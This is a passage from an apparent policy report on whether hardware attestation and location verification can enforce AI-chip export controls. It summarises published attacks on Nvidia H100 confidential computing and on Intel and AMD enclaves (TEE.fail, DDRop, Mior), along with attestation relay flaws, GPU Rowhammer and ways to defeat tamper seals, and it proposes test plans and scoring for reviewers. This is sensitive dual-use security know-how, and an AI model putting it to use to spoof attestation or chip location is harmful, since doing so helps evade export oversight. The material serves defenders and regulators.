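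The firewall does most of what Nvidia says it does. The 1,042 fields that remain readable may be harmless, since administrators need some access to manage the GPU, and Gu and colleagues did not show that any of them is dangerous. They asked Nvidia to explain what the fields are for and why they have to stay readable. Someone with Nvidia's internal documentation could presumably answer that quickly, so it is an example of what reviewers lose by working without it.

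In the Bridge stage, the researchers identified six paths by which data travels between the protected virtual machine and the GPU. They decoded 1,588 types of command and logged 4,394 memory transfers.

| Data path | What Gu and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU's control processor | Encryption covers the contents but not the surrounding metadata. A hostile operator can follow the commands' progress and may be able to reorder, repeat or drop them. |
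| Memory transfers through the control processor | The contents stay protected, but timing may give away the size of a transfer. |
| Reports of memory faults | The contents stay protected. The operator can see that a fault has occurred, which is a low risk. |
| Unified memory (one address space for the processor and the GPU) | Most of the traffic stays protected. Some queue data and completion signals do not, though the GPU's signature checks may prevent misuse. |
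| Memory scrubbing (wiping memory before reuse) | The operator can read the wiping commands and tamper with the signal that wiping has finished. |
| CUDA (Nvidia's platform for running programs on GPUs) | Unknown, because the software that handles it is closed. |

CUDA carries the customer's data, programs and model weights, but Gu and colleagues could not fully examine its security. They saw Nvidia's closed-source driver collect encryption keys but could not see what it did with them, so they could only describe what a secure design should do.

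When the researchers disclosed these findings to Nvidia, they recommended encrypting the exposed metadata and making the timing less revealing. Most of these leaks would matter to a hospital that rents GPUs but much less to BIS, which has no need to keep a smuggler's data private. The command path could be an exception, because if a future control sent licences or usage reports along it, the designers would have to assume that the chip's operator can drop or reorder those messages.

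The study also provides limited evidence about attestation. Gu and colleagues mapped how the H100 proves its identity, but their experiments focused on the firewall and data paths, and they did not set out to forge an attestation report.

### Attacks on the server's processor

An H100 can provide confidential computing only when it works with a server processor that has its own trusted execution environment, such as Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. The protected virtual machine runs on that processor, holds the customer's data before it goes to the GPU, and has full privileges to configure the GPU. Gu and colleagues conclude that anyone who compromises the virtual machine has effectively undermined the GPU's protection too.

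*TEE.fail*, published in October 2025 by Chuang, Seto and colleagues from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a small company, showed that someone could carry out this attack with equipment costing under $1,000, much of it second-hand. Earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at around $170,000. The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system.

The team extracted Intel processors' attestation keys from fully updated machines. With one of these keys, they could sign a false statement that any computer was running a protected environment. They then ran GPU workloads without protection and still passed Nvidia's attestation. They also presented an Nvidia attestation from one computer as if it came from another.

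The researchers broke Nvidia's GPU attestation without extracting a key from an Nvidia GPU. SecurityWeek quotes their explanation that Nvidia's scheme uses the protected virtual machine as its trust anchor, so breaking the processor's protection also breaks the GPU's attestation. The GPU's signature was genuine, but it no longer showed that the customer's work was running on that GPU or under any protection.

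The researchers told Intel about TEE.Fail in April 2025, Nvidia in June and AMD in August, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*. AMD said it had no plans for a fix because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP (The Hacker News, 2025). In its security notice *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel stood by its earlier statement that such attacks are out of scope. Intel had also indicated that no update could change how its current processors encrypt memory. Nvidia acknowledged the issue and was reportedly preparing a statement.

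DDRop, a September 2026 attack by a team from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google, costs even less. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) puts the parts at $159 per device, not counting labour or research. The attacker must control the server's software and have physical access once, for a few minutes, to fit the device. The TEE.fail equipment could only observe the server's memory and had to slow it down, which makes tampering easier to notice. DDRop runs at full speed and changes the data in memory. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes it as the first active attack of this type on DDR5, the memory in today's cloud servers.

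DDRop exploits a missing check in Intel and AMD processors, which encrypt memory but do not verify that data is the latest version. That check is hard to provide for the large memories that cloud servers use. On Intel's TDX, the researchers read another customer's protected memory. They also got a virtual machine running software they had chosen to produce a valid attestation report describing somebody else's software. The memory read worked only in TDX's default mode, but the false report would also work in its stronger optional mode. AMD's SEV-SNP is also vulnerable to interference. The researchers notified both companies before publishing, and both had already declared this type of attack out of scope.

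For anyone who relies on attestation, a false report signed with a genuine key is in one way worse than a stolen key. Intel can revoke a stolen key once it learns of the theft, but with DDRop the key never leaves the processor, which uses it to sign a false report.

Mior is an attack on AMD's SEV-SNP that a team at ETH Zurich made public in November 2026. *Mior* (2026) presents it as software-only, and it does not require anyone to attach equipment to the memory. The attacker needs control of the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machines, and of the BIOS, the firmware that starts the server. The server must also contain a device such as a graphics card. The researchers have not estimated the attack's cost, but a server's operator would normally already have everything it requires.

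With that access, the team could read and change a protected virtual machine's memory, and make a malicious machine's attestation reports describe a harmless one. The memory attack succeeded in all 1,000 attempts, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). The team tested one processor, from AMD's Zen 5 generation, and considers the two previous generations potentially vulnerable. Some of the researchers had already published two other attacks on the same part of AMD's start-up process, and AMD's fix for one did not stop Mior.

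AMD responded to Mior with a fix. It lists security firmware dated 12 August and planned to give server makers the remaining update in December. It responded differently to TEE.fail because of what it had promised customers. AMD tells them that SEV-SNP does not trust the BIOS, so an attack through the BIOS breaks that promise. It makes no such promise about physical attacks, so it regards TEE.fail as outside its responsibility, even though the loss to the customer is much the same.

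### Genuine reports from the wrong machine

TEE.fail used one computer's attestation on behalf of another, which is an example of a more general problem. When a browser connects to a bank, the bank's server presents a certificate showing whose server it is. Some confidential-computing protocols replace this certificate with attestation evidence, which shows how the server is configured. In *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026) modelled these protocols mathematically to check whether their security goals held. They found that a connection meant for one server could end up at a different one.

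*RATS Security Considerations* (2026) describes an attack that requires control of the network and the attestation key of any one machine in the world. The customer's confidential data goes to a machine the attacker controls, while the check appears to pass. The document is a draft from the IETF, which writes internet standards, and is not an adopted standard. Its analysis is mathematical and so has no equipment cost, but TEE.fail gives an idea of what obtaining a key might cost.

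The researchers reported the problem to an IETF working group in February 2025. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), a team led by Sardar had by July 2026 tested seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection, and none prevented a relay. The affected systems include one that Meta uses for WhatsApp and a product from the German company Edgeless Systems. The flaw is listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities with a high severity rating. Another IETF working group is adding formal verification to its process.

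*TEE Anchor* (2026) presents the problem as less stubborn. It distinguishes diversion, where the connection goes to another machine, from relaying, where an attacker sits between the two ends and reuses genuine evidence. It argues that well-designed protocols resist relaying by tying the evidence to details of the particular connection, and that newer protocols probably will too. For both problems, it proposes extra proof that the machine belongs to an organisation the customer trusts and is in a place where physical attacks are infeasible.

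According to another version of the IETF draft, diversion becomes possible when the evidence lacks a unique hardware identifier. Nvidia's GPUs are less exposed because every H100 has its own key and certificate, but the verifier has to use that identifier. BIS would learn very little by confirming only that a genuine Nvidia chip had responded. It would need to identify the chip and check it against its record of what the exporter shipped.

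### Memory errors in workstation GPUs

GPUThor is an attack on Nvidia GPUs, though not the kind that data centres buy for training large models. Researchers at the University of Toronto used Rowhammer, a known effect in which heavy use of one part of a memory chip flips bits in neighbouring parts. They tested four workstation cards, the RTX A6000, A5000, A4500 and A4000, and all were vulnerable. The attacker only needs to be able to run an ordinary program on the GPU, for example as another customer on a shared card. The attack takes mainly computing time and no special equipment.

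The usual defence against Rowhammer is error-correcting code, or ECC, which repairs single flipped bits and detects double ones. With ECC off, the cards had between 72,000 and 377,000 flipped bits per gigabyte, according to The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026). With ECC on, a day's testing of one part of an A6000's memory produced 11 errors that the card detected but could not repair, and one that it did not detect. Each of the 11 stops all work on the card until someone resets it. The team then gained full control of the host computer.

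Nvidia had recommended ECC in July 2025, after the same team's earlier attack flipped just 16 bits per gigabyte on an A6000. ECC stopped that attack, but about a year later it was no longer enough. The researchers now suggest that customers avoid sharing GPUs, watch the error counters and restrict untrusted programs.

### "Out of scope"

Chip makers have an engineering reason for excluding physical attacks. Chuang and colleagues explain that an older Intel design for personal computers had stronger memory encryption but could protect only 512 megabytes. Intel weakened the encryption to cover a terabyte, about 2,000 times as much, because cloud customers needed that capacity. Restoring the old guarantees at that scale is still a research problem.

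The exclusion can also be reasonable for the customer. A large cloud company has locked buildings, staff records and a reputation to protect, and a customer who distrusts it can go elsewhere. Many customers worry more about an intruder who breaks into the cloud's software remotely, or an administrator who has a password but no access to the server racks. Confidential computing is still worth having against both. The customer does have to trust the cloud company, however, and the TEE.fail poster tells users they must make sure they do.

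De Meulemeester and colleagues are less forgiving of this exclusion, pointing out that vendors sell confidential computing as protection "even from the cloud provider". They say the people who might get the brief access DDRop needs include rogue technicians, anyone who handles the server during delivery, and law enforcement with the power to compel access. A customer worried about a foreign government might not find the exclusion reasonable.

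Under an export control, though, the argument for it fails, because the attacker may own both the chip and the building. An owner with thousands of chips can ruin a few while learning how to attack them, and won't report signs of tampering to the maker.

This problem already affects some blockchain networks. They let any computer join if it passes attestation, wherever it is and whoever owns it, so that nobody has to trust the operators. Chuang and colleagues demonstrated their attack on several such networks, including BuilderNet, which handles millions of dollars' worth of transactions a month. They showed that a dishonest operator could extract BuilderNet's secrets and profit from them without being detected.

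After TEE.fail, several of these projects began checking that the hardware sits in a secure cloud data centre, or accepting only particular processors known to be in safe places. *TEE Anchor* proposes a similar remedy. This is sensible for these projects but circular for an export regulator, because it requires already knowing where the chip is and who has it, which is what the regulator wants attestation to establish. An inspector could find out by visiting the site, but that would involve some of the work the chip was meant to save.

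Vendors who say that physical attacks are out of scope are warning people not to rely on their products against such attacks, so these findings don't make them dishonest. If BIS relied on today's confidential computing to restrain a chip's owner, the mistake would be mostly BIS's.

### What carries over to chip-level controls

TEE.fail, DDRop and Mior all broke server processors from Intel or AMD. A control that relied on the host computer to verify the GPU would inherit those flaws. But these results don't prove that chip-level controls can't work, because the flaws would not automatically carry over to a control that ran entirely on the GPU's own security processors and reported to a server outside the owner's reach.

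The GPU's own key also looks harder to get at. The GPU's memory is inside the same package as the processor, so an attacker can't simply fit a device between the two, as with ordinary server memory. Gu and colleagues expect that opening the package would be technically difficult and would probably destroy the chip. This is an informed judgement, not a test result. TEE.fail gives some reason for caution, because people had dismissed memory attacks as laboratory exercises needing expensive equipment until Chuang and colleagues carried one out for less than 1% of the earlier cost.

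Location verification measures the distance to whatever holds the key that signs the reply, so it is only as reliable as the chip's protection of that key. The damage from an attack would depend partly on whether it has to be repeated on each chip. With one stolen Intel key, an attacker could vouch for any number of machines. With GPUs, a regulator with a good list of exported chips could notice the same identity appearing twice and have Nvidia revoke it. That would limit the damage from a single theft, but it wouldn't help with a flaw that made every chip sign false reports.

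Fixes also depend on the chip owner's cooperation. AMD can close Mior because cloud companies want the update and will install it, but a smuggler would rather keep the flaw. Attestation reports the firmware version, so the verifier could refuse any chip with outdated firmware. But if the flaw lets the owner falsify the report, the verifier can't trust the version number. Refusing a chip also has no effect unless failing the check has consequences.

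Other findings have little bearing on these controls. Leaks of customer data on the H100's data paths are a privacy problem, with no obvious use to a smuggler. GPUThor concerns GDDR6 memory, while the H100 uses high-bandwidth memory, so its bit-flip rates are not direct evidence about AI accelerators. It is more useful as a warning that security assurances can become outdated. A regulator who had approved a control in 2025 because ECC stopped Rowhammer would have needed to reassess it in 2026.

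### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already uses some of this hardware against smuggling through its Fleet Intelligence service. The service was largely optional until Nvidia announced a new requirement for non-US cloud providers, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*. The announcement gave no start date and did not specify which chips the requirement covers, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Nvidia also hasn't said what will happen to companies that refuse. Nobody outside Nvidia has checked its claim that the service covers more than 100,000 GPUs.

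Customers install a small program, called an agent, on each server. Nvidia designed it mainly to help them run their data centres. It reports:

- power use, temperature and how busy each GPU is;
- memory errors and faults in the links between chips;
- driver and firmware versions;
- signed measurements from the GPU, which Nvidia checks daily or on request.

Nvidia also collects anonymous data about faults across all its customers, which it plans to use for predicting failures.

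The agent's source code is public, as are several Nvidia tools it uses, including the software that collects the attestation evidence. The rest of the system is closed, including the monitoring service that runs in Nvidia's cloud, the separate Nvidia service that determines whether each chip passes attestation, and the GPU firmware that produces the measurements.

This split is more useful to a customer worried about spying than to BIS. BIS wants to know whether a dishonest owner could fool the system, which depends heavily on the firmware and on what Nvidia's servers do with the data. Publishing the agent's code can't settle that, particularly since the agent runs on a computer the owner controls.

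How the service determines location is also unclear from the outside. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that it uses server telemetry and communication delays, but Nvidia's product description mentions only the zones in which customers enrol their machines. A zone named by the customer is much weaker evidence of location than a measured communication delay.

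Voltgrid News cites a CSET estimate that delay-based location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, the case that most concerns BIS, but not to reliably separate neighbouring data centres. The checks also don't show who is using a chip over the internet. The same report includes a warning that well-resourced adversaries could make a chip appear to be somewhere permitted.

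Companies that want to keep buying from Nvidia have a good reason to cooperate. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a server company with a hub in Malaysia, said his firm would certainly adopt the tool if promising to do so helped customers get approval (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). This incentive should produce good coverage of honest buyers, but BIS learns less about buyers who install the agent to look honest.

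Nobody appears to have published an independent security review of Fleet Intelligence or its location check. Research on Nvidia's older hardware can't substitute for one, because Gu and colleagues studied the H100, and Fleet Intelligence offers attestation only on the next two generations. They also found signs in Nvidia's driver code that Blackwell, the first of those generations, can start its security processors in a different order, so even their description of the H100 may not apply to the chips that Nvidia now wants to track.

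## How does a reviewer test a chip-level control?

There does not seem to be a published procedure for reviewing chip-level controls in particular. Reviewers would have to borrow from fields that already test hardware against people who want to defeat it, mainly smart-card certification and the testing of security seals. Combining the two gives roughly this order:

1. Write down exactly what the control guarantees.
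2. Decide who might try to defeat it, and with what resources.
3. List everything the guarantee depends on, including staff and buildings.
4. Test each of those parts.
5. Test the whole system under the conditions a real adversary would have.

### The claim and the adversary

"The chip reports its location" is too vague to test. A better claim would be "Whenever the server accepts a reply from chip 12345, that chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server." A tester can look for a counterexample to this claim, and can see that the maker promises nothing about the chip's location between checks. An operating licence needs at least two such claims, one that the chip stops within a stated number of days after its licence expires, and another that only the licensing authority can stop it.

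The literature has two ways of describing the adversary in a threat model. One, from CNAS, distinguishes three settings in which a control might operate: minimally, covertly and openly adversarial. Roughly, a chip owner in the first setting has little reason to cheat, one in the second would cheat but wants to hide it, and one in the third doesn't care who finds out.

Ansari sorts adversaries by what they are able to do:

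| Adversary | Attacks to expect | What the control has to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Companies avoiding licence costs or reporting duties | Mostly on software and firmware | Cheating costs more than complying |
| Well-resourced groups outside government | Physical attacks on selected chips, with equipment already on the market | Cheating costs more than complying |
| States | Laboratory attacks on individual chips, or interference with design and production | Cheating leaves traces that inspectors can find |

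A reviewer needs to describe both an attacker's ability and its attitude to detection, because the two vary separately. A state that has signed an agreement and still admits inspectors has an excellent laboratory but also a reason to avoid leaving signs of tampering. A smuggler with chips in Shenzhen has far less money and no such reason, since no BIS inspector will ever see the chips. CNAS thinks tamper-evident hardware could be enough where somebody can occasionally inspect it. Ansari's standard for states also depends on inspection, so it works against a state that cheats covertly but gives no protection once the state expels the inspectors.

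Whether a design passes review can depend on which adversary the reviewer assumes. Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors is a tight budget for each of the security blocks that would halt an unlicensed chip, based on how much space proper defences against the middle group of adversaries take up in smart cards and payment terminals. The same blocks might be adequate against a company that only tampers with software.

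CNAS proposes that the Commerce Department grant export licences for different regions according to a chip's security features, so that officials rely on a control in easy settings before hard ones. A review would then support a licence for a particular setting, and the maker would need another review before selling the chip somewhere riskier.

### The parts a control depends on

A control usually depends on more parts than its description suggests. O'Gara and colleagues list several that designers would draw on, including protected memory, meters, clocks, a secure power source and counters that can only go up. If a chip's owner can set its counter back, an offline licence for one month's computing lasts forever, however good the cryptography is.

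The list has to extend well beyond the chip:

| Part | What might be wrong | How a reviewer can test it |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol (the messages between chip and server) | A genuine message proves less than the server assumes | Model the protocol mathematically and search for cases that break the claim |
| Chip logic | An undocumented route leads to the control's functions | Read the design files, simulate them, and try unexpected inputs on real chips |
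| Firmware | It has bugs, or the chip accepts old versions that do | Read the source code, rebuild it, compare it with the released version, and try to install old versions |
| Physical protection | An owner can reach the keys before the chip erases them | Attack sample devices and record how many the testers ruin |
| Key handling at the factory | Somebody copied the keys before the chip left | Visit the site and trace everyone who could have reached them |
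| Servers and staff | An intruder or employee can alter results or approve bad firmware | Test the servers for break-ins, interview staff and watch them handle staged incidents |

Reviewers should pay particular attention to whether the chip's owner can reinstall old firmware, because a security fix does little good if the owner can restore the version that had the flaw. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that the H100 appears to have protection against this, but that the protection is probably not secure enough. It concludes that new chips might be necessary, so a reviewer who confirms the weakness may have no fix to recommend for chips already sold.

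Key handling is harder to examine, because the evidence is spread across several companies. Flashbots' *ZTEE2 Supply Chains*, from a blockchain research company, estimates that as many as ten parties may have access to a chip during packaging, testing and other steps before delivery. A reviewer has to establish when the maker puts the secret into the chip and who handles it after that. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, surveyed attacks from the design stage through to manufacture and found that no single countermeasure gave enough protection. (Whether the finished silicon matches the design is a separate question, which involves imaging the chips.)

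European certification rules already partly cover the review of confidential designs. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA, calls for a site audit where security depends on the maker keeping sensitive design information confidential. Laboratories usually have to review the most closely held material, which only a few individuals know, on the maker's premises. An AI chip maker worried about trade secrets could cite this as a workable precedent.

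Reviewers can easily overlook the staff who use a control. Roger Johnston led a team that tested security seals at Los Alamos, a US national laboratory, and describes its method in *Assessing the Vulnerability of Tamper-Indicating Seals* (2005). The first step is to find out how people really use the device. Johnston advises talking to junior employees, because managers, designers and vendors often have an incomplete or unrealistic picture. For a location check, those employees would include whoever is on duty when 40 chips in Malaysia stop responding.

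The maker can speed up the testing of individual parts considerably by supplying special samples. Certification laboratories sometimes get "open samples", which let them run their own test programs and bypass some defences, or samples whose secret keys they already know. A tester who knows the key can see after a few hours whether an attack is recovering the right digits, then estimate how long the rest would take. The laboratory still has to work out how hard the attack would be for somebody who had only an ordinary chip.

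ENISA expects about three person-months of testing for a new smart-card chip, depending on its complexity. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, and nobody could examine all of them in that time. A review on this scale is realistic only if the maker keeps the control in a small, separate part of the chip and the reviewers can confirm that the rest of the chip doesn't interfere with it.

A control may fail even if each of its parts passes review. In the TEE.fail attack, the GPU's signature was genuine, and the server processor attested to a protected environment that did not exist. A flaw in one part may also give an attacker nothing useful. ENISA's companion document for devices in protective enclosures, *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), counts an attack as complete only when the attacker reaches whatever the device protects, so defeating one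 sensor on the way is not enough. Reviewers therefore have to trace what an attacker could ultimately achieve with each flaw before they can tell whether it matters.

The last four of the 12 steps in Johnston's method are perfecting the attacks, demonstrating them, rigorously testing them, and rigorously testing the countermeasures. These steps are often the first to be cut when money is short, and sponsors are rarely willing to pursue them because they are slow, expensive and hard to make realistic. Johnston adds that they also make security managers uncomfortable by showing vividly that the weaknesses exist.

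### Scoring how hard an attack is

Reviewers who break a control need a way to express how difficult it was. Common Criteria, the international standard for certifying the security of IT products, does this with a score called attack potential. ENISA's February 2025 text sets out the version for smart cards and similar chips. A European expert group endorsed the text that March, but the European Commission still had to formally adopt it before it became binding.

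The score covers two phases. "Identification" means working out the attack and showing that it works. "Exploitation" means repeating it on another device, and the scheme assumes that a different attacker does this using the first attacker's instructions. In the table below, the first number in each pair is for identification and the second is for exploitation.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time | Under an hour: 0/0. Under a day: 1/3. Under a week: 2/4. Under a month: 3/6. Over a month: 5/8. Over four months (exceptional cases only): 6/10 |
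| Expertise | Layman: 0/0. Proficient: 2/2. Expert: 5/4. Experts in several fields: 7/6 |
| Knowledge of the device | Public: 0/0. Restricted: 2/2. Sensitive: 4/3. Critical: 6/5. Known to only a few individuals: 9/not practical |
| Devices needed | Under 10: 0/0. Under 30: 1/2. Under 100: 2/4. Over 100: 3/6 |
| Equipment | None: 0/0. Standard: 1/2. Specialised: 3/4. Bespoke: 5/6. Several bespoke types: 7/8 |
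| Open samples or known secrets | Public or not required: 0. Restricted: 2. Sensitive: 5. Critical: 9. (Identification only) |

The laboratory adds up the points. A device with a total of 0–15 gets no rating. A total of 16–20 means it is resistant to attackers with Basic potential, 21–24 Enhanced-Basic, 25–30 Moderate, and 31 or more High. If any factor makes the attack "not practical", the rating is automatically High. The easiest successful attack determines the result, so a device with one attack at 40 points and another at 17 is rated as resistant only to attackers with Basic potential.

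Equipment counts as standard if it costs up to €10,000, specialised between €10,000 and €200,000, and bespoke above that.

In a hypothetical example, an AI chip needs a licence to operate, and a team gets it to run without one. The team takes more than a month (5 points), needs experts in two unrelated fields (7), uses documents that the maker shares under a confidentiality agreement (2), ruins 25 chips (1) and uses a machine costing €400,000 (5). The score for identification is therefore 20 points. Somebody following the team's instructions would need under a month (6), one expert (4) and a similar machine (6), but no confidential documents and fewer than ten chips. This adds 16 points, and the total of 36 earns a High rating.

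If a company then starts selling a €50,000 tool that automates most of the attack, a proficient user can repeat it in under a day, and the exploitation score drops to 9 points. Under ENISA's rules, the original development effort still counts until a date that the certification body eventually sets. A laboratory scoring the attack after that date might count only what a buyer of the tool still has to do.

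| Factor | Before the tool | Tool on sale | Development no longer counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 5 + 6 | 5 + 3 | 2 + 3 |
| Expertise | 7 + 4 | 7 + 2 | 2 + 2 |
| Knowledge | 2 + 0 | 2 + 0 | 0 + 0 |
| Devices | 1 + 0 | 1 + 0 | 0 + 0 |
| Equipment | 5 + 6 | 5 + 4 | 3 + 4 |
| Total | 20 + 16 = 36 | 20 + 9 = 29 | 7 + 9 = 16 |
| Rating | High | Moderate | Basic |

If the tool's price later falls below €10,000, the total drops to 12 and the chip no longer qualifies for any rating, even though it hasn't changed. A rating therefore needs a date, and a regulator that relies on the rating needs someone to keep monitoring the tool market.

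ENISA also gives no exploitation points when the first attack reveals a master key common to every device, because later attackers have nothing left to do. If the imaginary licence depended on such a key, the original attack would score 20 instead of 36, and the chip would drop straight from High to Basic. The Clipper chip's family key was a shared secret of this kind.

The scheme fits smart cards better than export controls, partly because the total doesn't show how the effort divides between the two phases. An attack that scores 27 points for development and 4 for repetition totals 31, which is a High rating, yet it would suit a smuggling ring with 10,000 chips well. BIS would learn more from the two subtotals than from the sum. Ansari makes the related point that states could attack chips one at a time in a laboratory, but that doing so by the thousand would be economically implausible.

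The scoring for the price of samples also fits poorly. At $30,000 each, the 25 ruined chips in the example would cost $750,000 but earn only one point in the table. In ENISA's separate table for devices in enclosures, an attack that needs more than ten fully working units can earn 20 points for that alone. A FlexHEG device is a chip inside an enclosure, so it could fall under either table. A reviewer should settle which one applies before testing starts.

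The enclosure table also awards points if the attacker has only a short time with the device before somebody might notice. This makes sense for a payment terminal in a shop, but under an export control the attacker may own the device, so this factor should earn no points. A maker that claims points for it has probably reused a threat model from another market.

The score is also partly negotiated. Evaluators often estimate the exploitation phase instead of carrying it out, the maker can challenge their figures, and the certification body decides if they can't agree. This is reasonable when nobody can measure exactly how difficult an attack is, but the difference between a 30 and a 31 may depend mainly on which side argued better.

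### A test plan for location verification

Location verification is a good example because its central claim depends on simple arithmetic. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a 10-millisecond round trip means the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away.

How useful that is depends on where the server is. Hainan, the Chinese province nearest to Singapore, is nearly 2,000 kilometres away, so a 10-millisecond reply to a server in Singapore rules out China. The same reply to a server in Hanoi would not, because the Chinese border is less than 200 kilometres from the city.

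The 1,000-kilometre figure also assumes that no part of the route is faster than fibre. A limit based on the speed of light is looser, but no cable can beat it. A reviewer should check which limit the system uses. Both work in the Singapore example, where the server could accept replies that take up to about 13 milliseconds before Hainan came within range at the speed of light.

Since the timing only locates whatever holds the chip's key, the reviewer has to check several assumptions before concluding that "this exported chip is in Malaysia":

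- Only this chip holds the key. That depends on how the factory handled the key and how well the chip protects it.
- The chip signs a fresh nonce each time.
- The server is where its operator says it is, its clock is accurate, and nobody has tampered with it. Avellar and Grunewald warn that an adversary who controls a server can falsify the timings directly.
- The identity in the reply belongs to a chip on the export record, and the record is right.
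- Somebody investigates if a chip replies late or not at all.

The first and third matter most, because if either is false, the answer can be wrong even when the signatures and arithmetic are correct.

A test plan could run like this:

1. Put chips at surveyed sites and time their replies for several weeks, including busy periods. Measure separately how long the chip takes to sign, because every millisecond it spends signing adds 100 kilometres to the limit.
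2. Find out how the system treats ordinary network delay. *Server Location Verification and Server Location Pinning* (2016), which concerns websites, cites research that puts the extra delay at the edges of the internet at about 5 milliseconds. It is tempting to subtract this from every measurement. But a chip with an unusually good connection would then get 500 kilometres of undeserved slack.
3. Check the servers against one another. Two servers at known sites can time each other, and if the result is faster than light allows, at least one of them has a wrong position or a bad clock.
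4. Send the system things it ought to refuse, such as an old reply, a revoked certificate, outdated firmware, and the same chip identity from two cities at once.
5. Switch some chips off without telling the operators, and record how long it takes anyone to react.
6. Give a separate team the budget and access that the threat model allows, and have it try to make a chip appear somewhere it isn't.

In the sixth step, the team could also measure the effect of two defences that Avellar and Grunewald mention: a registry that ties each chip to a site, and a denser network of servers around countries where diversion is likely. It would make attempts with and without each defence. The useful result would be the cost of the cheapest successful attempt, given separately for the first chip and for each additional chip.

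The early steps mostly measure false alarms, which matter even at low rates. A system that checks 100,000 chips once a day and wrongly flags one check in 1,000 would produce 100 false alarms daily. Avellar and Grunewald want anomalies to trigger video or on-site inspections, and BIS could not carry out that many. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 consecutive checks without a false alarm. In practice they would need more, because the results of repeated checks on one chip at one site tend to be correlated.

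Such statistics apply only to accidents. An adversary looks for one case that works and then repeats it, so 3,000 correct answers from honest chips provide hardly any evidence about the sixth step.

### What tests of security seals found

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that a strong FlexHEG would make location checks unnecessary, since regulators could control the chip remotely wherever it was. That control depends on the enclosure, and nobody has a FlexHEG enclosure to test. But researchers have tested hundreds of examples of a simpler device with a related purpose, the tamper-indicating seal. A seal is supposed to show that someone has opened a container, but it doesn't prevent them from opening it.

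Johnston's Vulnerability Assessment Team tested tamper-indicating seals at Los Alamos and later at Argonne, another US national laboratory. An early study, *Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals*, covered 79 seals, some already in use or under consideration for nuclear security. The researchers defeated all 79 with quick, low-tech methods. *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) covered another 198 seals and demonstrated 289 different attacks, which defeated every seal.

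The fullest figures come from Johnston (2006), in *New Research on Tamper-Indicting Seals*, which covers 244 seals and 393 attacks. To count as defeating a seal, an attacker had to remove it and then reseal the container, with the original seal or a counterfeit, in a way that would get past the normal inspection. For the fastest attack on each seal, the results were:

| | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
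| Time to carry out the attack | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Cost of tools and supplies | $78 | $5 |
| Cost of attacking another seal of the same design | 62 cents | 9 cents |
| Time to devise the attack | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |

The most expensive of the 244 seals cost 10,000 times as much as the cheapest, and some were electronic. Price made almost no difference to how long an attack took, with each extra dollar adding about 0.3 seconds. According to Argonne National Laboratory's *Defeating Existing Tamper-Indicating Seals*, over half of the seals were in use for critical applications and about 19% had a role in nuclear safeguards.

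The results have some weaknesses. The times are for one person who had practised the attack thoroughly, and learning an attack often took much longer than devising it. More importantly, the team did not try most of the attacks on unsuspecting inspectors. It confirmed 7% in rigorous blind tests with the seals' users or inspectors, and another 7% in less formal tests. For 22%, users watched a demonstration and agreed that the attack would work, and for 30%, a briefing was enough to persuade them. For the remaining 34%, no user was available, so the team relied on its own judgement.

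The finding that "all the seals failed" therefore rests partly on experts' belief that they would fail. But the users who agreed had good reason to defend their seals, and the rigorous tests alone produced more than 25 successful attacks.

It's unclear how far this carries over to chips. A tamper-responding enclosure with sensors and a battery is more sophisticated than most seals, and ENISA's scoring for enclosures assumes that attackers may need milling machines and X-ray equipment. But Johnston's results are a good reason not to treat a high price or a sophisticated design as evidence of security. In *Some Comments on Choosing Seals & on PSA Label Seals* (2006), Johnston warns that makers and users typically overestimate how hard their seals are to defeat. A reviewer should therefore try simple attacks on an enclosure first, as Johnston's team did even with high-tech seals.

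The assessors found simple and cheap countermeasures for about 60% of the attacks, and more of these involved changing how people install and inspect the seal than redesigning it. Countermeasures for a further 27% were feasible but harder. The team advised training inspectors on the particular seal they use, with samples already attacked, so they know what to look for. Los Alamos National Laboratory also stressed that a security programme doesn't automatically fail because someone can defeat one of its seals.

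A recent smuggling case suggests that the human side matters just as much with AI chips. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, who allegedly showed inspectors non-working replicas of servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, after the real ones had gone to China. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's law firm. No enclosure would have helped the inspectors detect the replicas, but trying to power up a few of the machines and have them attest probably would have.

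Johnston disagrees with certification laboratories about what a test is for. Johnston thinks the purpose is to find improvements, so a seal cannot "pass" a vulnerability assessment, and an assessment that finds no weaknesses is worthless and should be redone. That is good advice for a maker with time to change its design, though Johnston complains that clients usually ask too late for that. But BIS would eventually have to decide whether to accept a chip, and for that it needs something like ENISA's bands, even if their boundaries are somewhat arbitrary. It might be sensible to use Johnston's kind of assessment while the design can still change, and scoring once it is final.

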